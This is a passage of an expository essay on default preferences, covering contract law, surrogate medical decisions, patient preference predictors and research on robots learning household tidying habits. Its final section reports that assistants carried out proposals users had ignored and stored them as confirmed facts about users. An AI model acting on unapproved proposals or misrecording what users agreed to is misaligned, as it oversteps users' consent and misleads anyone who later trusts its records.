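Even where a trade has a settled practice, lawmakers may not know enough to write it into a rule. Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, illustrate this with the time a buyer has to report defective goods. Wheat spoils and machines don't, so they need different deadlines. The right deadline also depends on how easily the buyer can discover the defect and whether the seller can repair it. Lawyers drafting rules for the whole American economy would need a separate deadline for each line of business. Schwartz and Scott argue that these lawyers could neither collect the necessary information nor write that many rules.

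The drafters mostly wrote standards instead. A rule specifies in advance what people must do, such as "report defects within ninety days". A standard, such as "report defects within a reasonable time", leaves a court to decide afterwards whether they did enough. The same standard can apply to wheat and to machines, but Schwartz and Scott think it does little for the parties. The parties could have written "reasonable" themselves at almost no cost, and they have to pay to argue about its meaning if a dispute arises. According to Schwartz and Scott, companies therefore contract out of such standards where the law allows.

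The default rules that last need hardly any local knowledge. If a seller fails to deliver, for example, a court can award the difference between the market price and the contract price without knowing anything else about the business. Schwartz and Scott argue that courts are better placed than drafters to find such rules, because courts try each rule in many trades, and a rule that companies repeatedly contract around doesn't survive.

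For household robots, this criticism applies mainly to the factory settings. An engineer writing a default for every kitchen is in the drafters' position, and "put things in a sensible place" only postpones deciding which places are sensible. But the robot in Paul's kitchen is more like a judge who visits the warehouse, because it can see the bowl and find out what else Paul has asked for.

Schwartz and Scott describe how commercial contracts use this kind of context. A franchise agreement may list many specific duties and then add that the franchisee must use "best efforts". The phrase is vague on its own, but a court can infer from the listed duties what the parties were trying to achieve, and use that to apply the phrase to something they hadn't foreseen. Similarly, if Paul has told the robot to lock up the medicines and keep the bleach on a high shelf, it can infer that he is worried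 about the toddler. It then has a good idea where to put a new packet of dishwasher tablets, which he has never mentioned.

Schwartz and Scott limit their argument to contracts between businesses. A company can pay a lawyer to replace a default that doesn't suit it, while many users of a household robot will never open the settings.

### A different default for each person

If one default can't suit everyone, the law could give different people different defaults. Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed this in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014). They would start with a sample of people who make careful, informed choices, and use a statistical model to find which personal characteristics and past behaviour go with which choices. Everyone else would then get the default that similar people chose. When someone dies without a will, for instance, the law could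 divide the estate the way similar people usually divide theirs, instead of using one formula for all.

One objection is that this is stereotyping. A woman might get a different default from a man with the same wishes only because most women want something else. Porat and Strahilevitz can answer that a single default also treats people as typical members of a group, only a larger one, and that anyone may opt out. This answer is weaker for a default based on nationality, which predicts everyday views poorly, so using it could offend many people and improve few guesses. A default based on Paul's own bowl avoids most of this problem because it depends on what he does rather than who he is.

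More accurate defaults also raise a privacy problem, because someone has to hold more information about the person. A household robot can't avoid seeing where the eggs are, but it doesn't have to send what it sees to the manufacturer, let alone to an insurer that wants to know about the locked medicine box.

People might also change their behaviour to get a better default. If careful customers automatically received a longer guarantee, some customers would try to look careful, and the data would become less reliable. This matters when a default decides who pays for something. It shouldn't affect most household habits, such as keeping eggs in a bowl, because nobody gains by faking them.

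### When the patient cannot be asked

A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't use a penalty default, because the threat of an unwelcome outcome can't make the patient speak. Withholding treatment until someone states a preference is also a choice, and it could kill the patient.

The situation is common. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite estimates that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when important ones are due. They describe a widely accepted order of precedence for deciding on a patient's behalf:

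1. Follow wishes that the patient expressed earlier, ideally in an advance directive, a document that states which treatments they would want.
2. If there are none, work out what the patient would have chosen from their values, past decisions and remarks. Lawyers and doctors call this substituted judgment.
3. If nobody knows anything relevant, do what is best for the patient by the standards of a reasonable person.

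Like the commercial code, this puts the person's own words first and general assumptions last. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking an expressed wish above even a very accurate prediction. The first is that the wish is better evidence. The second comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is an act as well as evidence. The patient makes a decision by writing it, and that decision deserves respect in a way that a forecast of it doesn't.

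The second reason also applies to trivial matters. If Paul says "put them in the fridge today", the robot should do so even if its records make it 99 percent sure that he prefers the bowl.

### Relatives against a crude rule

Many patients leave no directive, so doctors ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of how well this works. Patients said whether they would want a particular treatment in imagined situations, such as being in a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time.

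Surrogates do better than a coin toss, which would be right half of the time on a yes-or-no question, though later writers sometimes describe them as no better than chance. Since a coin toss is easy to beat, a better test is whether surrogates do better than someone who has never met the patient but knows what most people want.

Shalowitz and colleagues made this comparison with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule ignores age, religion and everything else about the individual. In the scenarios where the researchers could apply the rule, it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for the surrogates.

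Both figures are higher than 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier. Shalowitz and colleagues left out scenarios for which surveys didn't show what the public would want, and many of the rest involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. They also had to decide whether a scenario's wording was hopeful or bleak when it gave no exact odds. The comparison somewhat favours the rule because it covers only cases with a known majority to follow.

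#### What a tie can hide

The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, so it is wrong about everyone who disagrees with that answer. Of every 1,000 answers, the rule gets 785 right and 215 wrong. The surrogates got 784 right, but they may have made quite different mistakes. If they recognised 107 of the 215 unusual wishes, they must also have misjudged 108 of the 785 usual ones. They would then have served the minority far better than the rule did, but some people in the majority worse.

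The tie also limits the gain from letting relatives overrule the rule. In this example, the surrogates depart from the rule 215 times and are right in 107 of those cases, about half. The proportion would be about the same however often they departed from it, because when two methods score equally on yes-or-no questions, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. A doctor who switched to the relative's answer at every disagreement would gain nothing on average. Switching would help only if relatives objected when they had a good reason and otherwise accepted the rule.

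### Why did knowing the patient help so little?

Shalowitz and colleagues say they don't know why surrogates are so often wrong, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The two most obvious remedies don't seem to work. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew* reviews more recent research with similar results. Earlier conversations mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, which suggests that talking increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

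One likely reason is that relatives have rarely seen the patient make a similar decision. A wife may have seen her husband make breakfast thousands of times but never seen him decide about a ventilator. She has to infer his choice from his general character, but a cautious man might refuse the ventilator because he fears suffering or accept it because he fears death.

Relatives may also fill the gap with their own views. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations for patients with dementia. This fits the false consensus effect, but the study concerned recommendations, and a relative may knowingly recommend something the patient would not have chosen.

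Some patients may not have a settled wish to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people taught a computer agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios, and 9 revised at least one preference along the way. One participant was at first willing to accept a lot of pain and expense for treatment, but lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario, explaining that resuscitation would be burdensome.

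Finally, a rule that ignores the individual is already right 78.5 percent of the time, so even perfect knowledge of the patient could improve on it by only 21.5 percentage points.

### Would the same be true of daily habits?

The findings of the 16 studies probably don't apply to household habits, at least those that others in the home can observe. More than 90 percent of the scenarios in the studies involved treatment to save or prolong life, which most people face rarely or never, while eggs need putting away every week. Anyone who lives with Paul has seen the bowl hundreds of times, and he would have corrected them if they had used the fridge. A robot that has worked there for a month has had some of the same opportunities to observe his habits and be corrected.

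Habits may also be steadier than views about medical care. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, participants' lifestyle preferences stayed stable while their views on the goals of care and on pain and cost kept changing. With only 15 participants this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that people know their everyday wishes better than what they would want in situations they have never been in.

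The medical results are more relevant to rare household decisions. If a pipe bursts while Paul is away, the robot may have to choose between saving his books and saving his grandmother's carpet. It will have learned little about that choice from a month of unpacking shopping, and his relatives might not know either. A simple rule about what most people would rescue could predict his choice as well as any of them.

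### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested improving their rule with data on how age, religion and other characteristics affect people's wishes. A computer program might then estimate, for instance, that 90 percent of people like this patient would refuse antibiotics in this situation. Later writers called such a program a patient preference predictor. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would not respect the patient, because it would be based on other people's values.

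In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a version meant to answer this objection. They begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no directive, and whose husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Their predictor would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on texts by or about her, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. The developers could repeat the medical material during training to give it more influence than her shopping history. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question.

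The predictor would also estimate how certain the patient was, how strongly she felt, and how much she would have wanted her family involved. Her wishes about family matter because some people care more about who decides for them than about the decision itself. A patient might want her husband to decide even if a computer would guess her wishes correctly and he would not.

#### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

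Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor (P4) faces a dilemma. If the patient's writings contain evidence of what she would have wanted, the family and doctors can read it directly, along with its date and context, which fine-tuning removes. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, drawn from patterns in other people's writing. That answer would be no more personal than the older predictor's, but it would look more personal.

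Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice told a friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A model that reports this adds nothing to what she told her friend. In another, her writings never mention the subject, and the model's confident answer is misleading.

The third version is the most realistic. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to favour the old view because it appears more often. The same could happen in a kitchen if Paul had refrigerated his eggs for twenty years and bought the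 bowl last month.

Marchegiani would prefer a program that searches the patient's writings and quotes the relevant passages on both sides, with their dates and sources, for the family and doctors to weigh. She admits that this is worse for privacy, because a search for views on life support could turn up an affair, and messages also contain other people's secrets. She suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

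The dilemma leaves out evidence that can lie between a clear statement and nothing at all. Suppose two answers seem equally likely at first and the records contain five independent clues, each favouring the same answer by 60 to 40. No single clue would persuade anyone, but together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which makes that answer 88 percent likely. A good statistical model might detect this combined effect, which a family reading excerpts could easily miss.

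Marchegiani could reply that being right isn't enough. She describes a model that infers Alice's wishes from her taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films, and objects that this would ignore Alice's values even if the guess were correct. Many people would agree when the question is whether Alice lives. The objection has little force when the question is where Paul's eggs go. Paul won't feel that the robot has violated his autonomy if it finds the right place by noticing that people with his brand of egg cup tend to own a bowl.

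Her alternative is also more practical in hospitals than in kitchens, because relatives have to make the decision anyway and can spend an evening reading excerpts, while a robot holding a carton has to act at once. The robot could still record its evidence. If Paul asks why the eggs are in the bowl, it could answer "because you moved them there on Tuesday," which he can check and correct.

### How accurate are the predictors so far?

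Researchers have begun to test preference predictors, though mostly not the kind that Earp and colleagues proposed. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared a model based on demographic data, one based on information that medical records are likely to contain, and one that also used richer information about preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

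In two other studies, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older language model, on simulated patients whose choices followed patterns in real patients' answers. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* simulated people with a history of cancer choosing between treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a conference abstract from May 2026, simulated people choosing between donor kidneys.

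| Study | People | Evidence about each person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* | 1,811 real | Survey answers | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 simulated | 28 earlier choices | About 70% |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 simulated | 1 earlier choice | 75.5% |
| | | 3 earlier choices | 78.2% |
| | | 5 earlier choices | 80.0% |

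These percentages come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Their meaning also depends on how one-sided the answers were. If 65 percent of the Swiss participants wanted resuscitation, for example, a program that always predicted "yes" would have scored 65 percent.

In the kidney study, going from one earlier choice to five raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. A single choice probably worked well mostly because nearly all patients want some of the same things, such as a kidney that works for longer. In the cancer study, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five earlier choices to 64 percent with ten and then levelled off. Simulated patients also follow a fixed formula, apart from random noise, so they never change their minds after a frightening conversation with a doctor.

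*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports a higher figure, 86.7 percent agreement between participants and the agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. This measures whether participants accepted the agent's answers after seeing them. *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, from Asia Research News, reports that in about 12 percent of cases the agent's answer contradicted a participant's first choice and the participant then came to agree with the agent. Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warned against treating the 86.7 percent as a measure of success, since people may simply go along with a machine that sounds confident.

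### The case for building it anyway

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answered their critics a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They accept that language models can be inconsistent and that rewording a question may change their answers, but point out that people have the same weakness. They see no reason in principle why a predictor couldn't overcome these problems, and think experiments should settle the matter. They cite the Swiss study as encouraging, two of whose researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised their proposal.

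They also cite *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), in which language models were given interviews with people and answered survey questions on their behalf with about 85 percent accuracy. Marchegiani objects that these models could draw on the interview text directly, whereas a fine-tuned model would have to rely on what it learned in training. The 85 percent also calls for caution because it is a ratio. The models matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time, and the people repeated their own answers two weeks later about 81 percent of the time. The result is still impressive, but it is close to others in this field.

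Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that avoids much of the dispute. The predictor could fill in a draft advance directive while the person is still well, and they could correct and approve it. If they did so carefully, doctors would later have an expressed wish to follow instead of a prediction. The risk, which Choo describes, is that people approve whatever the machine has written.

A harder problem is how to check a predictor on the patients it is meant for. Those who die can't say whether it was right, and the illness may have changed those who recover. Earp and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, including asking relatives, and that researchers can at least compare methods by asking healthy people hypothetical questions. A household robot can test itself much more directly by predicting where Paul will put the eggs, leaving the carton on the counter, and seeing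 what he does.

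## How can an agent learn one person's or household's defaults?

Researchers mostly study this question with tidying tasks, because people tidy very differently and it is easy to check whether an object ended up where its owner wanted it. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange the same objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. They compared each pair of people with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of placements the two share by the number of distinct placements either made. The index averaged 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. Since an object that two people place differently counts as two distinct placements, these averages mean that two people put roughly half of the kitchen objects and a little over a third of the living room objects in the same place.

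Some of these differences wouldn't bother anyone, since a person may be happy with either of two shelves. But a robot has a lot to learn before it can tidy Paul's kitchen as he would, and on the first day it has hardly any evidence about him.

### Borrowing from people with similar habits

The robot's manufacturer may know more about its other customers than about Paul. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) applied collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films and products, to this kind of knowledge. It predicts one person's unknown answers from the answers of people who have otherwise responded similarly. The researchers asked 1,284 people whether they would put certain pairs of groceries on the same shelf. Each person answered no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1) for about 30 of 179 pairs,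 and the method had to predict the rest.

It predicts person j's answer for pair i as

r_ij = μ + b_i + b_j + s_i · t_j.

Here μ is the average of all answers, b_i measures how much people in general like to keep this pair together, and b_j measures how inclined this person is to keep any two things together. The last, personal term is the product of s_i and t_j, two short lists of numbers that the method computes from the known answers. It is large when the pair has the qualities this person sorts by. Suppose the first three terms add up to 0.5 for Paul and some pair, which means "maybe". If his other answers make the last term 0.4, the prediction becomes 0.9, close to "yes".

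Abdo and colleagues scored the predictions with the F-score, which combines the share of predictions of each answer that are right with the share of true cases of that answer that the method finds. With 20 known answers per person, the method scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.45 for giving everyone the average answer. It still scored 0.60 with only eight well-chosen questions. The average did badly because it was often "maybe". In a test with 12 known answers, the average identified only 19 percent of the pairs that people definitely wanted together, while the personal predictions identified 49 percent.

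In effect, this method still uses a population default, but one drawn from people who answer like Paul. That works for habits that tend to occur together. If customers who keep eggs in a bowl have nothing else in common, an agent can't tell from the rest of Paul's shelves that he keeps his eggs in one.

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) applied the same idea to exact positions. They collected arrangements from 75 people, set eight people aside for testing and trained a neural network called NeatNet on the rest. The network condenses a person's arrangement into a short list of numbers, the user vector, and then reconstructs the arrangement from it. The vector is too short to store every position, so training favours information that helps predict the positions of many objects at once. With two numbers per person, the vectors for dining table arrangements formed separate clusters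 for left-handed and right-handed people.

When Kapelyukh and Johns hid the fork from a test user's table, NeatNet's guess at its position was off by 1.2 centimetres on average, while the average position among the training users was off by 15 centimetres. For the plate, the average position did slightly better than NeatNet, with an error of 1.6 centimetres instead of 2.0. Presumably nearly everyone puts the plate in the middle, but people put the fork on different sides, so its average position suits few of them. These figures are rough because there were only eight test users, but they show that personal evidence can help more with one object than with another on the same table.

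### Turning a few examples into a rule

Collaborative filtering and NeatNet both need data from many people. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) instead gave a language model a handful of examples from one person and had it write a general rule. In one case, the examples put yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. The model summarised these as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, then used the rule to place clothes the person hadn't mentioned.

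On 96 written scenarios, the model put 91.2 percent of new objects in the right place when it first wrote a rule based on the examples. It placed 78.5 percent correctly when it saw the same examples but didn't write a rule, and 45.6 percent when it had only common sense to go on. Random guessing would have placed about 30 percent correctly, since the scenarios had 3.5 possible places on average. A real robot using the method put 85.0 percent of objects in the right place.

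The 45.6 percent doesn't measure how often common sense would fail in ordinary homes, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included many different ways of sorting. Most of the scenarios also followed neat rules, so they were easier to summarise than a real cupboard. In Paul's kitchen, a few examples such as milk, butter and yoghurt could lead an agent to the rule "fresh food goes in the fridge", which is wrong about the eggs. But Paul could read and correct this rule, whereas he could do little with a NeatNet vector.

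### Past arrangements and current shelves

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) replaces such invented rules with arrangements made by real people. For its test, PARSEC, 72 people each arranged six sets of household objects in one piece of furniture or room, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet, producing 432 arrangements. In a comparison of fridges, people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next than simulated users who followed fixed rules.

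A program in this test is given five of a person's arrangements and has to complete a sixth, from which Ramachandruni and Chernova have removed some or all of the objects. It can combine the person's past arrangements with what is on the shelves now. In one of their examples, a user has put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times. The bread is now on the bottom left, and the user wants the peanut butter next to it because both are for sandwiches. The program needs the past arrangements to learn that this user groups things for sandwiches, and the current one to locate the bread.

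Ramachandruni and Chernova's own program, ContextSortLM, uses a language model in three steps:

1. It writes a set of rules for each past arrangement.
2. It merges these into one record, which can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object.
3. It reads this record together with a list of what is already on the shelves, and continues the list with the new objects.

They compared it with older methods, including ConSOR, which looks only at the current shelves, and a version of APRICOT that summarises past arrangements in ordinary text. APRICOT normally asks the user questions, but this version could not.

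| Method | Evidence about this person | Objects placed where the person had put them |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Past arrangements and current shelves | 59% |
| APRICOT without questions | Past arrangements and current shelves | 53% |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current shelves | 37% |
| Collaborative filtering | Past arrangements | 28% |
| NeatNet | Past arrangements | 28% |

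The programs at the top of the table use both kinds of evidence, but they also use a language model, which the bottom three don't. Ramachandruni and Chernova blame NeatNet's low score partly on having few training examples for each piece of furniture. The table is therefore a poor guide to how well NeatNet would work for a company with thousands of robots.

The scores also count a placement as wrong if the person would have accepted it but happened to choose another shelf that time. To see how much this mattered, Ramachandruni and Chernova recruited 108 people to study a user's past arrangements and judge four of the programs' arrangements. The judges said ContextSortLM matched the user's preferences perfectly in 38 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the type of furniture. APRICOT did slightly better on furniture with identical shelves but managed only 7 percent on furniture with different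 kinds of surfaces, where it tended to put too many things together. The judges had never met the users, so they were also guessing what someone else would want.

When the furniture was nearly empty, the programs were better at working out which objects belonged together than at choosing a shelf for them. This makes sense if people largely agree about which objects go together. A robot could then use common knowledge to keep the tea with the coffee, and would need evidence about Paul mainly to learn which cupboard to put them in.

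#### One small model per home

A language model may not be necessary for most of this work. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, developed a program called APOLLO, which trains a small model from scratch for each person and home. The model sees only that person's past arrangements and runs on an ordinary processor. It learns a list of numbers E(x) for every object x, and scores each surface s by

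score(x, s) = E(x) · v_s + b_s.

The list v_s combines what the model has learned about the surface with what is on it now and how the rest of the scene looks. The number b_s reflects how often the person uses that surface overall. The model converts the scores into probabilities and compares the two highest. If the bowl gets 0.70 and the fridge 0.20, APOLLO chooses the bowl. If they get 0.48 and 0.40, the gap of 0.08 is below the 0.15 threshold that Collin and Ayub used for PARSEC, so a language model decides instead.

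APOLLO placed 61 percent of the PARSEC objects correctly, while the small model alone and ContextSortLM each scored 59 percent. APOLLO queried the language model for only 23 percent of objects. The two-point gain is small, and Collin and Ayub chose the threshold by testing several on predictions they had already made, which may have raised the score slightly. More strikingly, a tiny model with five examples did as well as GPT-4, though this was the June 2023 version and a current language model would probably do better.

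In PARSEC, every object has a place somewhere on the furniture. A robot in a real kitchen also has to recognise that a screwdriver doesn't belong in the pantry and leave it alone. Collin and Ayub built a second dataset, APOR, to test this in whole rooms. A language model invented APOR's 30 users, gave them ten styles of organising, such as keeping everything within low reach, and produced their arrangements. Nobody checked whether real people organise their homes like this.

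On APOR, APOLLO handled 39 percent of objects correctly and ContextSortLM 25 percent. APOLLO's advantage came entirely from objects that should be left alone, where it was right 47 percent of the time and ContextSortLM 22 percent. ContextSortLM did better on objects that had a place, with 30 percent against 25. The overall result therefore depends on how many objects should be left alone, a number that Collin and Ayub partly set. These scores help compare the programs' strengths but can't predict how either would do in someone's home.

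APOLLO's way of handling doubt is also limited, because the language model has more information than the small model about what people usually do, but not about Paul. If five past arrangements leave it unclear where his eggs go, giving the same arrangements to the language model may just bring back the population default, while Paul could settle the matter in a few words.

### Learning what made the difference

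The methods so far learn where a person puts things, but a robot could generalise further if it knew why. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for clues to the reason in cases where someone carries out the same instruction in two different ways. In their example, a person steers a robot to a bin with the instruction "throw away the can". They drive straight over a shirt on the floor in one case, but go around a drill in another. The instruction mentions neither object, so something unstated must explain the detour.

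The method works as follows:

1. It looks for two demonstrations that differ clearly even though the instruction makes the same objects relevant in both.
2. It gives a language model a description of both scenes and asks which hidden preferences could explain the difference, and how likely each one is.
3. If one explanation stands out, it adopts that one. Otherwise it asks the person.
4. It asks the language model which objects matter in view of this preference, and trains the robot to attend to those.

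To decide whether an explanation stands out, Peng and colleagues calculate the entropy of the probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. If it is above 1, the robot asks the person. With natural logarithms, two explanations with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, so the robot goes ahead. Four equally likely explanations give 1.39, so it asks.

After seeing the detour around the drill, the robot also avoided a laptop, which had not appeared in any demonstration. In Paul's kitchen, the method might learn that he puts the dishwasher tablets on a high shelf when the toddler's chair is out and under the sink when it isn't. A robot that only counted placements would treat both places as acceptable, and might put the tablets under the sink when the chair is out.

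The evidence for the method is still limited. In nine simulated tasks it tended to do better than methods that ignored hidden preferences, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. Most of these preferences were also ones nearly everyone shares, such as not sweeping food across a hot stove, so the tests measured the language model's common sense more than its ability to understand an individual. For personal preferences, such as a favourite food, the model's guesses were appropriately more spread out, and the method had to ask. In a study with 12 people, robots trained on the participants' answers did better than robots that guessed. Participants also found it much less frustrating to describe a preference in a sentence than to pick the relevant features from a list.

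Fashae and colleagues instead start from a fixed set of reasons. Their participants rated how much each of four considerations had guided them: what fits the space, what is convenient for everyday use, what belongs together, and where most people would expect to find things. Higher ratings for the first three were associated with greater satisfaction with the finished room, but the evidence for the fourth was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.62, 95 percent confidence interval 0.91 to 2.90). Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense mainly rules places out. For example, it rules out leaving the milk on the counter, but people can still choose among several cupboards for the cups.

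A robot can turn such ratings into weights w₁ to w₄, score an arrangement on each consideration, and look for the arrangement with the highest weighted sum. Fashae and colleagues tried this for four participants, and the planner put between 40 and 90 percent of objects where the participant had. It did worst for someone whose equal ratings for all four considerations gave it little guidance. Four hand-picked people can't show how well this method would work in general. One advantage of the method is that the robot can explain its choices, for instance by telling Paul that it left the mugs by the kettle because he uses them every morning.

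### Starting from a culture and correcting for the person

If the robot knows Paul's cultural background, it could start with what is usual in that culture and revise its guesses as it gets to know him. The European-Japanese project CARESSES designed care robots for older people on this principle. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2018) includes a scene, written by nursing experts, in which a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old who moved from Cyprus to Britain when she was 20. The robot has information that Greek Cypriots tend to address older women respectfully, so it asks whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria, and she says yes. After 55 years in Britain she might just as well have preferred Maria, but because the robot asked, she could have corrected it with one word.

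*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea in care homes in England and Japan. Some residents had a robot that started with topics and greetings typical of the culture they identified with, which was English, Indian or Japanese. In the second week, it shifted towards what it had learned about the individual. A second group had a robot that also adapted over time but had a more limited, generic starting point, and might ask an English person about sumo wrestling. A third group had no robot.

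Thirty-three residents completed the trial, and only three of them were Japanese. Emotional wellbeing developed better among residents with the culturally informed robot than among those with no robot. But the difference was also significant when Papadopoulos and colleagues combined both robot groups, so residents may have benefited just from having a robot to talk to and play music with. The trial was too small to show whether the cultural starting point added anything.

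A robot should give its cultural guess little weight, because by the earlier estimate a person's country can explain only a few percent of the variation in views on everyday behaviour. Where households differ widely, as in the egg version of the Beta example, a single observation in the home should count as much as everything the robot assumed beforehand.

The CARESSES robot also applied what it learned to related topics. If an English resident liked sumo, it guessed that they might like other aspects of Japanese culture. Such a guess may reduce the number of questions the robot has to ask, but it can also replace one stereotype with another. Paul's chopsticks, for instance, are weak evidence about how he would like people to greet him.

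### How a robot can learn the wrong thing

#### A slip or a second place?

Suppose Paul is distracted and once puts a coffee mug in the fridge. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that ContextSortLM is sensitive to such accidents. This is partly a result of its main strength, which is that it accepts several places for an object, so it can easily add the fridge to the list.

Repetition helps to distinguish an accident from a real second place for an object. Suppose people put a mug in a given odd place by accident 2 percent of the time, but use a real second place 20 percent of the time. Before looking, the robot assigns a 10 percent chance to the fridge being a real second place. If it then sees the mug in the fridge in one of five arrangements, that chance rises to 33 percent. If it sees the mug there in two of the five, the chance rises to 86 percent. After one sighting, the robot should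 therefore keep using the cupboard but keep a record of the observation.

Objects that are already misplaced when the robot starts seem to do less harm. When Collin and Ayub deliberately misplaced two of ten objects on the shelves, APOLLO's accuracy fell only from 35.9 to 35.4 percent, and ContextSortLM's from 24.3 to 22.9 percent. They didn't add similar errors to the past arrangements the programs learned from.

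The robot can also mistake its own work for Paul's. If it puts the eggs in the fridge on Monday and finds them there on Friday, a program that only records positions will count this as evidence that Paul keeps eggs in the fridge. The robot then becomes more confident each week without learning anything about Paul. To avoid this, it has to record who put each thing where.

#### A habit that has changed

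None of these tidying tests includes a person who changes their habits halfway through, and Collin and Ayub leave the problem to future work. A robot that simply counts where a person puts things adapts slowly to a new habit. If it has seen Paul put eggs in the fridge for 50 weeks and then in a new bowl for four, the bowl accounts for only 7 percent of its observations.

The robot could give older observations less weight. If each week counts for 20 percent less than the week after it, the four weeks with the bowl make up 59 percent of the total, and the robot switches. But a single slip last week would then count for 20 percent of the total, compared with about 2 percent in the simple count. Any discount that helps the robot notice changes sooner also makes it more easily misled by accidents.

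A bowl that wasn't there before suggests that Paul has made a deliberate change, and the robot could ask whether he wants his eggs there from now on. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of personal assistants based on language models, distinguishes between historical data, which describe what a user is generally like, and data from the current interaction, which show what they want at the moment. The current data are also used to update the historical data, so a wish for today can become part of the user's permanent profile.

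#### An arrangement for one occasion

People often agree to something only for a particular situation. Paul might tell the robot to have dinner ready at seven while his parents are staying. When they leave, the robot should not keep serving dinner at seven as if this were his habit.

Chen and colleagues, whose experiments on accepted and ignored proposals came up earlier, also tested such limits. The user accepted an assistant's proposal, but only for a certain situation. The assistant later faced a pair of cases, one in that situation, where it should act, and one outside it, where it should ask. The best combination of language model and memory system got both cases right in 43 percent of the pairs, and most combinations scored below 30 percent.

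The 43 percent came from a model that had the whole conversation, so forgetting isn't the main explanation. When models had the full history, 71 percent of their errors occurred even though the relevant evidence was available to them. Memory systems made errors at different stages. LangMem lost much of the information when it wrote the memory, while A-Mem usually stored it but often failed to retrieve it.

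Storing more can even make things worse. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave an assistant the content of earlier proposals without saying whether the user had accepted them. With one combination of model and memory, the assistant carried out 53 percent of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26 percent.

For example, when two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user in 86 to 100 percent of cases. A person or program that later read such an entry would have no reason to doubt it.

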